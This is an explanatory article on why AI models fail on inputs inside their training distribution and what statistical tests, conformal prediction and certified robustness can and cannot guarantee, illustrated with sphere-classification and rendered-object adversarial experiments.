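# Failures inside the training distribution and what they imply for safety guarantees

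## What "in-distribution" means and what a safety guarantee promises

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network on 20 million randomly sampled inputs and found no errors. They then searched deliberately for errors and found inputs of exactly the same kind that the network misclassified.

A failure inside the training distribution is a mistake on an input that could have been among the examples the model learned from. These failures matter for safety because developers rely heavily on testing to show that a system is safe, and a test covers only a sample of the inputs the system will receive. How much a test with no errors proves depends on what it measured and on what people mean by inputs "of the same kind" as the training examples.

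### Training, testing and the i.i.d. assumption

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, millions or billions of them in a modern neural network. Training adjusts these numbers until the function gives the right outputs on a collection of examples. A flexible enough model can do this by memorising the examples. Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, describes a system that marks tumours on brain scans. If its makers train and test it on the same patients, it can score perfectly and then fail completely on the next patient. So developers train on one part of their data and test on the rest. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls holding out test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

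Princeton University's *Introduction to Machine Learning* explains the logic with an invented survey. Researchers pick 200 of a town's 31,000 residents at random and look for a formula that predicts weight from height, exercise and calories. They fit the formula to 160 people and test it on the other 40, and the typical error is 10 pounds in both groups. The 40 represent the town the way a poll's respondents represent an electorate, so the typical error for the whole town is probably close to 10 pounds, though there is some chance that the sample was unlucky.

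The comparison with polling works only if the 40 come from the same population as the people the formula is later applied to. In machine learning, this condition is called the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption. It means that training, test and deployment inputs are all drawn independently from one probability distribution, D, which sets how likely each possible input is. The *Generalization* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning acknowledges that this assumption is strong, but adds that without any such assumption "we would be dead in the water".

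Either half of the i.i.d. assumption can fail. Lecture slides from Columbia University give an extreme example of failed independence, a data set made of one example copied over and over. Every copy has the right distribution, but the whole set is only as informative as one example. The "identical" half fails when the distribution changes. If everyone in the Princeton town starts eating more and exercising less to gain weight, the formula describes a population that no longer exists. Such change is close to normal for language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model's outputs influence its users, the users adapt their prompts, and further training changes the model they will use next.

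### Average error and worst-case error

The quantity that a held-out test estimates is the average error:

R = P(f(x) is wrong), for x drawn from D.

Outside artificial settings nobody knows D, so nobody can compute R directly. Testers count the errors on m held-out examples and divide by m.

Worst-case error is the most harmful error the model makes on any input in a stated set, regardless of how probable that input is.

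A toy model answers questions about medicine doses in a world with only ten possible questions. Nine are common and turn up 11.1% of the time each, while the tenth turns up 0.1% of the time. The i.i.d. assumption holds perfectly in both testing and use. The model answers the nine correctly and recommends a fatal dose on the tenth. Its average error is 0.001, but its worst-case error over the ten questions is 1, the maximum. A test of 1,000 random questions has a 37% chance of missing the tenth question (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). In a million real uses, the model will recommend a fatal dose about 1,000 times.

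Real systems show a similar gap between the average and the worst question. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on medical questions and measured how often their answers contained high-risk errors. The average rate across questions was 12.0%, and it fell to 2.6% when the models also received clean evidence. On the worst question, 33 of the 34 models made a high-risk error. The study does not show where these benchmark questions fall in the models' training distributions, so it illustrates the gap without establishing its cause.

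Even a low average error rate can produce many failures when a system is used at scale. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that developers may evaluate a system on thousands or even millions of inputs before it receives billions in deployment. An error rate of one in ten million would produce about a hundred errors over a billion inputs.

Ordinary training also optimizes average performance, and the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that this can leave the probability of rare, very harmful events uncontrolled. Developers can train against the worst case instead, by searching for the most damaging small change to each example and training on the result. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, find that this works but is often too conservative and lowers ordinary performance, so they propose a target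 between the average and the worst case.

Good average performance is enough in some settings. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the delay (counted in decisions) before developers can retrain the model on what just happened, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano aims to keep the total shortfall, compared with a model that always acts as intended, within a constant times ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the allowed shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows. A change in the inputs also does little harm in such a setting, because developers can retrain the model before the damage mounts. The argument is heuristic for neural networks, as Christiano says, and it needs ρk to be small, so it doesn't cover the dosing model, where a single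 wrong answer can be fatal.

The average is also based on inputs drawn at random from D, whereas a malicious user keeps rewording a request until one version causes a failure. Gal concludes that in this setting testers can at most estimate or bound the true risk.

### Three senses of "in-distribution"

So far, "the same kind of input" has meant a draw from D. People use "in-distribution" in at least two other ways, and much disagreement comes from confusing these meanings.

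"In-distribution" originally described data sets. A test set is in-distribution if the same process produced both it and the training data. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents and tested on new ones.

People also call a single input "in-distribution", often meaning that it lies in the support of D, the set of everything that D can produce, however rarely. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) uses this boundary and studies test inputs from regions where the training density is zero.

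In a stricter usage, an input is in-distribution only if D puts much probability near it. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), which concerns models that simulate atoms, describes a method that estimates how densely the training data cover the neighbourhood of a new input. The result is a matter of degree and depends on how the inputs are represented. A sparse region is a part of the support with so little probability that the training data contain few or no examples from it.

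An input can lie in the support and still be in a sparse region. In the Princeton survey, a random draw could pick a resident more than seven feet tall. But if only three of the 31,000 residents are that tall, a training sample of 160 will miss all three more than 98 times in 100. In the invented figures, the formula is off by about 22 pounds for such people, compared with 10 for the typical resident, but this barely changes the average error. The Princeton University notes list these residents, who are in the population, alongside the people of Timbuktu, who are outside it, as groups for whom nobody should expect the formula to hold.

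The opposite mismatch is also possible. Suppose D is a bell curve centred on zero, and someone tests a model on a thousand values that are all very close to zero. Each value is where D is densest, but it is implausible that all thousand were drawn from D.

Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that loose use of the term may lead people to believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, ask researchers who claim robustness to name the changes they tested. With language models, it is hard to tell where the training distribution ends. To get a clear case of out-of-distribution input, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch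 on machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors, then fed it stories with typos.

### The view that failures come from distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the distributions that produce the training data and the deployment inputs. Many people believe that failures come mainly from this shift. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus writes that he argued in 1998 that neural networks can generalise within the distribution of their training data, but that their generalisations tend to break down outside it. An MIT lecture by Beery similarly contrasts the standard case, where the training and test distributions are equal, with the real world, where they differ.

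In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut turns the belief into an explicit argument about safety. The system hopefully did nothing bad during training, since otherwise nobody should have deployed it. So if it does something bad in deployment, the likely cause is a difference between the two environments. In one of Plaut's examples, networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on unseen X-rays from the same hospital. In another, an agent in the video game CoinRun learned to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall.

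These cases support the widely accepted claim that shift causes failures, but they don't show that a system will be free of failures without it. By the end of training, the CoinRun agent still failed to collect the coin in about 5% of levels, even with the coin in its usual place. The weak step in the argument is inferring that there were no failures because nobody saw one. The dosing model's developers, for example, have a 37% chance of seeing no failure in testing, even though the model can fail. Plaut acknowledges this problem and excludes from the framework failures that already existed in the training environment but that testers missed "due to rarity". The size of that excluded class is an empirical question.

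Part of the dispute is only about the label. Plaut counts jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards, as an adversarial form of distribution shift. If "in-distribution" describes data sets, that is right almost by definition, because a collection of inputs that someone deliberately searched for is never a random draw. If it means "in the support", some of the same inputs may be in-distribution. The choice still matters for design, because Plaut's remedy is an agent that recognises unfamiliar situations and then asks for help or acts cautiously. Such an agent has no reason to stop when it makes an error on an input that looks familiar.

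### The four parts of a guarantee

A safety guarantee is a claim with four parts, and it is hard to assess if any of them is missing. The property states what the system must do or never do. The set of inputs states where the claim applies, and for an average it must also fix how likely each input is. The probability is an upper limit, ε, on how often the system violates the property there. The confidence, 1 − δ, describes the evidence: a procedure with 95% confidence will certify a false limit in at most 5% of the tests that people run with it. In one line, with confidence at least 1 − δ,

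P(f(x) violates the property) ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is then "probably" below one per million miles in the same operating conditions. The test supports that claim with only about 63% confidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time. The result also doesn't cover new conditions, for instance if other drivers learn to cut in on autonomous cars.

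*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives a more ambitious example. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The system here is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Its developers train it through debates in which one AI system attacks another's answers and a human judge decides who wins. The developers must defend four claims: training has come close to the best possible play, near-best play means few mistakes, continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below ε, and an error rate of ε cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome. The last claim applies Christiano's low-stakes condition to the agent.

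| Part | Test drive (Dalrymple and colleagues) | Research agent (Buhl and colleagues) | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | No need for the test driver to step in | No misaligned output | A precise written specification |
| Inputs | Miles in the same operating conditions | Research tasks met in a restricted deployment | Every input that the proof covers |
| Probability of violation | Below one per million miles | At most ε | Zero |
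| Confidence | About 63% | No figure; it rests on the four claims | Complete, if the assumptions hold |

Only the proof limits the worst case. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) presented quantitative assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors as a goal, but said that existing methods could not yet give strong ones for the behaviour of frontier systems. Buhl and colleagues say much the same about their own sketch. That leaves claims about averages, and Dalrymple and colleagues observe that any such claim from testing assumes that test inputs are similar enough to deployment inputs.

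Even when that assumption holds exactly, a low average allows three kinds of failure. A model can err on an input very close to one it handles correctly, as *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) showed with images of objects. It can err throughout a sparse region, as the weight formula does with the town's tallest residents. And a language model asked an ordinary question can get a long-tail fact wrong, meaning one that its training data stated once or a few times.

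## What statistical theory guarantees when test and deployment data match

If the i.i.d. assumption holds exactly in both testing and deployment, it is possible to prove a limit on how far a model's test error is likely to be from its true error, without knowing D or how the model works inside. But these proofs concern the average error, and guarantees for particular inputs or groups of people are much harder to obtain.

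### The Hoeffding bound

The basic theorem rests on an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives it in this form for a single, fixed model. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

Here R is the average error, R̂ is the share of test inputs the model got wrong, n is the number of test inputs, and ln is the natural logarithm. The developers choose δ, the risk they will accept of drawing a misleadingly easy test set, and the resulting claim has confidence 1 − δ. The square root is the margin added to R̂ to allow for such a test set.

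Say a model gets 2% of 10,000 test inputs wrong and the developers set δ at 0.05. Since ln(1/0.05) is about 3, the margin is √(3/20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. They can claim with 95% confidence that the average error is at most 3.2%. They would need four times as many test inputs to halve the margin.

A test sample can still be unrepresentative by chance. In the textbook's example, a fair coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row, and someone who sees only those flips cannot tell that the coin is fair. The probability of such a misleading sample falls exponentially as the number of test inputs, n, grows. This result comes from multiplying one factor for each input, which is valid only if the inputs are independent.

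Researchers with little data often use cross-validation, which loses this independence. They split the data into parts, then test on each part a model trained on all the others. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) points out that the training sets overlap, so the results depend on one another, and splitting the data into more parts does not necessarily add evidence.

Developers must also fix the model before they look at the test data, or they repeat the mistake of testing the tumour-marking system on its own training patients. They make a milder version of this mistake when they try several models on the same test set and keep the best. If they fixed all M candidates in advance, the bound still holds with ln(M/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 test inputs, the margin rises only from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points.

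Getting a truly random test set may be harder than any of this. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that makers of image datasets usually choose some categories and fill each with pictures from search engines or cameras, which isn't random sampling. A hospital can come close by testing a model on every X-ray it took in a year, provided its X-rays change little from year to year. Even then, the result applies only to that hospital.

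### The rule of three

Safety tests often find no failures, and in that case the Hoeffding bound requires far more samples than necessary. It uses only the fact that each result lies between 0 and 1, so it allows for results that vary as much as coin flips, even though a model that almost never fails gives nearly constant results. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) compares it with a sharper bound for a test of how often a model gives ridiculous answers. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.052% takes fewer than 10,000 questions with the sharper bound. With the Hoeffding bound, it takes about 5.5 million, even if the model answers all of them sensibly.

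For a clean test there is a simpler calculation. Let p be the probability that the model fails on a random input. The probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which gets smaller as p gets larger. At some value of p, a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a test with no failures would be less than 5% likely, so 3/n is an upper limit with 95% confidence.

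Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medicine has used it for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that no patient had during a drug's trials.

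By this rule, a model that answers a million random prompts without a failure has a failure rate of at most three in a million. At that rate, it would fail 30,000 times in ten billion prompts.

| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Expected failures at that limit in ten billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 30 |
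| 30 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 |

The last column is the failure rate times the number of uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to turn measured failure rates into expected failures. To bring the limit down to one expected failure, developers therefore need to run three times as many tests as the system will have uses, all without a failure. The same arithmetic applies in physical engineering. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a limit for road vehicles of one failure per 100 million driving hours. To show this by testing alone, a manufacturer would need 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving. For this reason, researchers look for ways to estimate probabilities that are too small to measure by sampling.

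The figure of 30,000 failures is an upper limit, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan, which causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent reacts badly. The rule of three puts an upper limit of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk, although nothing suggests that the new agent is worse. If doctors start with the belief that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, the 167 clean cases can bring their best estimate down to 0.022%. That estimate depends heavily on their prior belief, which the rule of three does not require.

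Treating the limit as an estimate can even make people less cautious. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 negative results. Using the limit, 3/13,000, as the test's false-alarm rate put the chance that she was ill at 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using the authors' best estimate of that rate.

### Why the bound names no input

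Two models could each fail three times in a million prompts. One fails at random, so a user who gets a bad answer can ask again and will almost certainly get a good one. The other fails every time on questions about one rare drug interaction, which make up three in every million prompts. Each model has a 5% chance of passing a million random prompts without a failure. Over ten billion uses, each will produce about 30,000 failures, but all of the second model's failures will affect people who asked about that interaction. The test estimates only R, which is the same for both models.

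Testers can apply the rule of three to a group of inputs, but then only the tests from that group count. If a million test prompts produced no failures and 100 of them were about children's medicine, the failure rate on that subject could still be 3%. If none were about it, the test puts no limit on that rate. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, warns that if real use concentrates on a region that the data cover poorly, the error there can be arbitrarily large.

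A test can rule out errors on a particular set of inputs if it includes all of them. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes measuring a model's "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which it makes no mistakes, because a random sample of problems can miss isolated errors. The 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 reliably multiplied numbers up to 20, and the 72-billion-parameter version up to 40. These results hold only for the prompts tested, since a different wording or context can still cause an error within those ranges.

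### Conformal prediction

Developers can have a model give a range of answers and limit how often the range misses the truth, instead of limiting how often the model is wrong. Conformal prediction does this for any model. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains it using the example of a doctor who wants to tell patients how much a drug will lower their blood pressure.

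In the simplest version, developers train a model on some patients and set aside, say, 99 others. They record how far off the model's prediction was for each of these others and sort the errors by size. Suppose the 95th smallest error is 4 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, the unit of blood pressure). If the model predicts that a new patient's pressure will fall by 12 mmHg, the doctor gives a range of 8 to 16 mmHg.

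The range is right at least 95% of the time. The new patient comes from the same distribution as the 99, so this patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 95 of those places it is no larger than 4 mmHg. The argument makes no assumption about the model or about D, so it holds even for a bad model, although the ranges will then be wide.

This property is called marginal coverage. If X is what the doctor knows about the patient, Y the true outcome, C(X) the range and α the permitted rate of misses, then

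P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability is an average over all patients. Conditional coverage is the much stronger property that most patients would probably assume they were getting:

P(Y is in C(X), given that X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for almost every x.

Suppose 5% of the clinic's patients are under 25, and the range is wrong for all of them but right for everybody else. Coverage is then 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%, so the doctor's claim of 95% marginal coverage is true. But a young patient who hears "95%" has been badly misinformed, because coverage for patients under 25 is 0%.

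### What is impossible, and what remains for groups

Barber and colleagues restate an earlier theorem showing that no useful method can guarantee every patient 95% coverage for every possible D. If a method has conditional coverage for every D, its ranges must have infinite average length at almost every x, except any single x that D produces with positive probability. When x includes continuous measurements such as weight, the data almost never contain another patient with exactly the same x. Unless we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, this patient could be an exception to everything in the data, and the only safe range is one that includes every possible outcome. This limit does not apply to the dosing model with ten questions, because its questions recur and testers could collect as many examples of the dangerous one as they need.

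Barber and colleagues then considered the weaker requirement of 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Developers can meet it crudely by giving everybody ranges with 99.5% coverage. These ranges miss only 0.5% of patients, so even if all of those patients belong to one group with a 10% share, the ranges miss only 5% of that group. But 99.5% ranges can be very wide, and the paper's main theorem shows that no distribution-free method can do much better. For groups as small as 1%, everybody would need 99.95% coverage.

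The theorem is so severe because it covers every conceivable group, including ones that nobody could describe. Developers can do much better if they list the groups in advance, set aside patients from each one, and calibrate the ranges separately, for example for men under 25 and for men between 25 and 35. Barber and colleagues prove that even an infinite collection of groups can work if it is simple enough for the amount of data. If the collection is too complex, developers have to fall back on the crude method.

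Recent research has mostly pursued such weaker targets, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists several of them alongside the impossibility theorems. People can belong to several groups, and *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes a method that handles a finite list of overlapping groups by solving a single optimization problem. In simulations with four overlapping groups, *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) found that two methods of this kind reached accurate coverage in the groups, while the standard method did worse. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) shows that developers who choose among several conformal predictors can also keep a group guarantee if they hold each candidate to a suitably adjusted standard.

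Coverage remains harder to guarantee for small groups. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) cites a bound on the coverage error that grows with smaller groups and more conditions, and shrinks with more data. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) compared its own method with an established one in patients at risk of Alzheimer's disease. Both restored coverage in the subgroups and performed alike on large demographic groups, but on rare clinical groups the study's own method reached the same coverage with ranges up to about 35% narrower.

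Developers also need at least 19 examples from a group to calibrate a finite 95% range for it separately. With 18 or fewer, the ranking argument requires an error larger than any they have seen. If a group makes up one in 100,000 cases, a random sample would need about 1.9 million cases to contain 19 of its members on average. Developers also have to identify the group first, so the method gives no protection in a sparse region that nobody has thought of.

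### Certified robustness

Certified robustness sets the distribution aside and proves something about the neighbourhood of one input. In the definition that Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, use, a model F is locally robust at an input x, within a radius r, if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

The expression ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between two inputs. For images, researchers often measure it as the largest change to any pixel value. The inputs within distance r of x form a "ball" around x. This ball usually contains far too many images to test one by one, so a proof has to use the model's internal structure.

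One way is to limit how fast the model's outputs can change. Suppose the model gives each label a score, and no score can change by more than L per unit of distance between images. At image x, the score for "panda" is higher than every other score by at least G. Within a distance r of x, the panda score can fall by at most Lr and a rival score can rise by at most Lr, so no attack can change the label if r is less than G/(2L).

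This guarantee covers the worst case, since it holds for every input in the ball, including the most improbable, but proving it takes a lot of computation. Exact methods either prove robustness or find a counterexample, but they are hard to scale to modern networks. Faster methods sometimes fail to certify an input at which the model is robust. Other methods add random noise and take many samples, so their guarantee holds only with high probability. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically try these sampling methods on 1% of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, because each certificate takes so long.

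A certificate proves that the model gives the same label throughout the ball, whether or not that label is correct. If the model mistakes a panda for a gibbon at x, it makes the same mistake everywhere in the ball. A photograph of a different panda will almost certainly lie outside the ball, and so may the same photograph after a slight rotation. Developers can report the share of test images that the model labels correctly and robustly, but this share is again an average over D, with its own Hoeffding margin. They can also run the check on each input in deployment and have the model abstain when the check fails, though the model will still give wrong answers that are stable enough to pass.

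Mangal and colleagues accept that the guarantee is local and defend it as a minimum requirement. They argue that nobody can formally define which inputs mean the same thing to a human, whereas a small ball around an input has an exact definition. Dietterich would also like proofs that cover the space between training examples, and proposes bounding how far a network's output departs from a straight line between each pair of neighbouring examples. The available methods may not scale.

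Access to a model's internals also matters because cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that black-box testing, which uses only inputs and outputs, cannot rule out hidden failures.

### When an average guarantee is enough

For many systems, an average is the right thing to guarantee. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word is often wrong, but the user sees the mistake at once and loses only a fraction of a second ignoring it. The total time lost depends on how often the suggestions are wrong, and hardly at all on which ones. The errors are also frequent enough that a few thousand tests measure their rate well. Robey and colleagues found that training against the worst case tends to lower ordinary performance, so training the keyboard this way to get a worst-case guarantee would probably make it worse.

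Engineers already set stricter limits on failure when the stakes are higher. Goldman and Tsotsos cite international limits under which a low-risk part in occasional use may fail up to once in ten uses, while a part in the highest risk class may fail at most once in 10,000. Whether the clean test of a million prompts is enough also depends on the stakes. It leaves 30,000 failures possible over ten billion uses. If each failure costs a dollar, that is $30,000, and few companies would pay for more testing to avoid it. The same test would be far too small if each failure were a fatal dose.

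Minor errors can also add up if they keep affecting the same people. A speech recogniser that mishears one word in twenty is a small nuisance if its mistakes are spread evenly across users. With the same average, it could mishear every word from 5% of its users and be useless to them. Real error rates can be very uneven. Goldman and Tsotsos mention programs that recognised gender much better in lighter-skinned men than in darker-skinned women.

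## Experiments in which the training distribution is known exactly

A random test puts a bound on how often a model fails, but it doesn't locate the failures. Researchers have to search for them, and with natural data it can be unclear whether a failure they find lies inside the training distribution. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a bus, taken from slightly below, as a snowplough. Researchers can't write down the distribution of photographs, so they can't determine whether this one falls inside it or just outside.

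When researchers generate all their training data from a formula they chose, they can check whether that formula could have produced a particular failing input. If it could, the input is in the support of the training distribution, and the failure cannot be blamed on an unfamiliar kind of input. The disadvantage is that these artificial data are far simpler than anything a deployed system receives.

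### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues' network, which made no errors in 20 million random tests, was trained on points from two spheres with the same centre. Each input is a list of 500 numbers that gives a point's position in 500-dimensional space. Half of the points lie on the surface of a sphere with radius 1, and the other half on the surface of one with radius 1.3. The network has to identify which sphere a point is on, and the point's distance from the centre is enough to determine this. All points on a sphere are equally likely, so the data contain no odd or borderline examples.

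The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, using each point once. The network made no errors on 20 million test points, half from each sphere. By the rule of three, this gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about 1.5 in ten million on its true error rate.

The researchers then searched for errors. Starting from a point that the network classified correctly, they changed its 500 numbers slightly in the direction that most increased the network's loss, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce. This moved the point slightly off its sphere, so they rescaled it back onto the sphere. They repeated these two steps up to 1,000 times, stopping at the first misclassified point. Because of the rescaling, every error they found is a point that the distribution could have produced, and its correct label is certain. Such a point is an in-distribution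 adversarial example, which is an input on which the model errs, found by searching within the distribution's support near an input that the model handles correctly.

On the inner sphere, the average distance from a correctly classified starting point to the nearest error was 0.18. When the researchers drew 10,000 random points on the same sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart, about seven times as far.

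The errors depended strongly on the number of dimensions. A network trained on 100 points in two dimensions made no errors on the circles. With fewer than 100 dimensions the search found no errors, though a failed search doesn't prove there are none. At 100 dimensions the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7, and at 500 it was 0.18.

### Why a tiny error rate still puts errors nearby

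Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit on how far away the errors can be. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a model misclassifies, n the number of dimensions, and d the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest misclassified point. Then, for any model at all,

d ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the average that a value drawn from a bell curve exceeds with probability μ.

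The proof begins with a geometric theorem from 1977. Of all the regions that cover a given share of a sphere, a cap, like the ice around the Earth's North Pole, is the furthest from the other points on average. So if a cap is close to most points, errors that cover the same share of the sphere in any other shape must be at least as close on average.

To find how far a cap is from a typical point, we can measure each point's height above the equator, from −1 at one pole to 1 at the other. The height is one of the point's n coordinates, and the squares of all n coordinates add up to 1, so the square of the height averages 1/n. In high dimensions, the heights of random points roughly follow a bell curve centred on the equator, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. With 500 dimensions, that is 0.045, so almost the whole surface of the sphere lies in a thin band around the equator.

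A cap that covers 1% of the sphere starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of about 0.10. A typical point is near the equator, so it has to move only about 0.10 to reach the cap.

| Share of the sphere misclassified | Limit on the average distance to an error (n = 500) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.27 |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 0.41 |

Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. Even in the last row, the nearest error is much closer than the closest two of 10,000 random points are to each other. The limit disappears only if the error rate is exactly zero.

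The trained network came fairly close to this limit. Its test on clean points from the inner sphere is consistent with an error rate of up to three in ten million. At that rate, the limit on the average distance to the nearest error is about 0.22, and the measured average was 0.18. The researchers then trained 60 more networks, using three designs and training sets that ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance was close to the limit. One design had eight layers and 29 million parameters, and its errors were about as far away as those of much simpler networks with the same error rate. On these data, then, a better design can increase the distance only by lowering the error rate.

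### A network with 500 readable coefficients

One of the designs, the "quadratic network", is simple enough for anyone to check without testing. It works by rotating the input to get 500 new coordinates, z₁ to z₅₀₀, and computing

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

where training sets the coefficients α. If the sum is more than 1, the network answers "outer sphere".

The network makes no errors if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1, and otherwise it makes some. The point on the inner sphere that lies along the first axis has a first coordinate of 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its sum is α₁, which must not exceed 1. The matching point on the outer sphere has a first coordinate of 1.3, so its sum is 1.69α₁, which must be at least 1. α₁ must therefore be at least 1/1.69, or about 0.59.

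When the network was trained on 50 million points, all 500 of its coefficients were in this range, which proves that it makes no errors anywhere on either sphere. A network trained on only one million points made no errors in 20 million random tests, but 325 of its 500 coefficients were out of range, according to the paper's main text (a figure caption gives a higher count). Gilmer and colleagues estimated this second network's error rate at 10⁻²⁰.

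A network with so many wrong coefficients can be this accurate because the mistakes cancel. A random point is spread over all 500 axes, so its sum is close to the average coefficient multiplied by the square of the radius. If the average is 0.8, the sum is about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, and the network classifies both correctly. A point on the inner sphere that lies mostly along one axis with a coefficient of 1.2 has a sum near 1.2, and the network puts it on the wrong sphere.

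With an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, ten billion random uses would almost certainly produce no failure. An attacker could still find one with a simple search, because almost every starting point is close to an error.

Another experiment shows that training to lower the average loss can raise the worst-case loss. The researchers started the quadratic network with all 500 coefficients in the correct range and continued training it. Its average loss on new points kept falling, but its worst-case loss rose steeply, and after 1,000 training steps the search could find errors again. The network can lower its average loss by becoming more confident about typical points, even while some of its coefficients drift out of range.

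The researchers estimate that a network of this kind for 2,000 dimensions could ignore 62% of the numbers it receives and still have an error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. An excellent result on random tests therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the rule its makers intended.

### Small movements of a camera

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, used computer graphics to produce about half a million images of three-dimensional objects in 11 categories, which are closer to photographs than spheres are. (The paper has also circulated as *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search*.) Ten numbers describe the camera, including its position, the spot it points at and its field of view, and eleven describe each light. The researchers drew all of these numbers from ranges they had chosen, so they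 could tell whether a scene was in the support of the training distribution.

The search starts from an image the classifier gets right. It makes a batch of small random changes to the camera settings, renders the new images and records how confident the classifier is in the correct category. The settings have to stay within the training ranges. Each new batch centres on the settings that lowered this confidence the most. The search ends when the classifier makes a mistake or after 15 rounds.

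For ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, the search found an error for 71% of the starting images by changing the camera, with an average change of 1.83% of the camera's range. When it changed the lights instead, it found errors for 42% of the images, with an average change of 6.52%. ViT, a vision transformer, did worse. The search found errors for 85% of the images with camera changes averaging 1.34%, and for 65% with light changes averaging 4.63%.

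| Classifier | Accuracy on random images | Errors found by moving the camera | Errors found by changing the lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |

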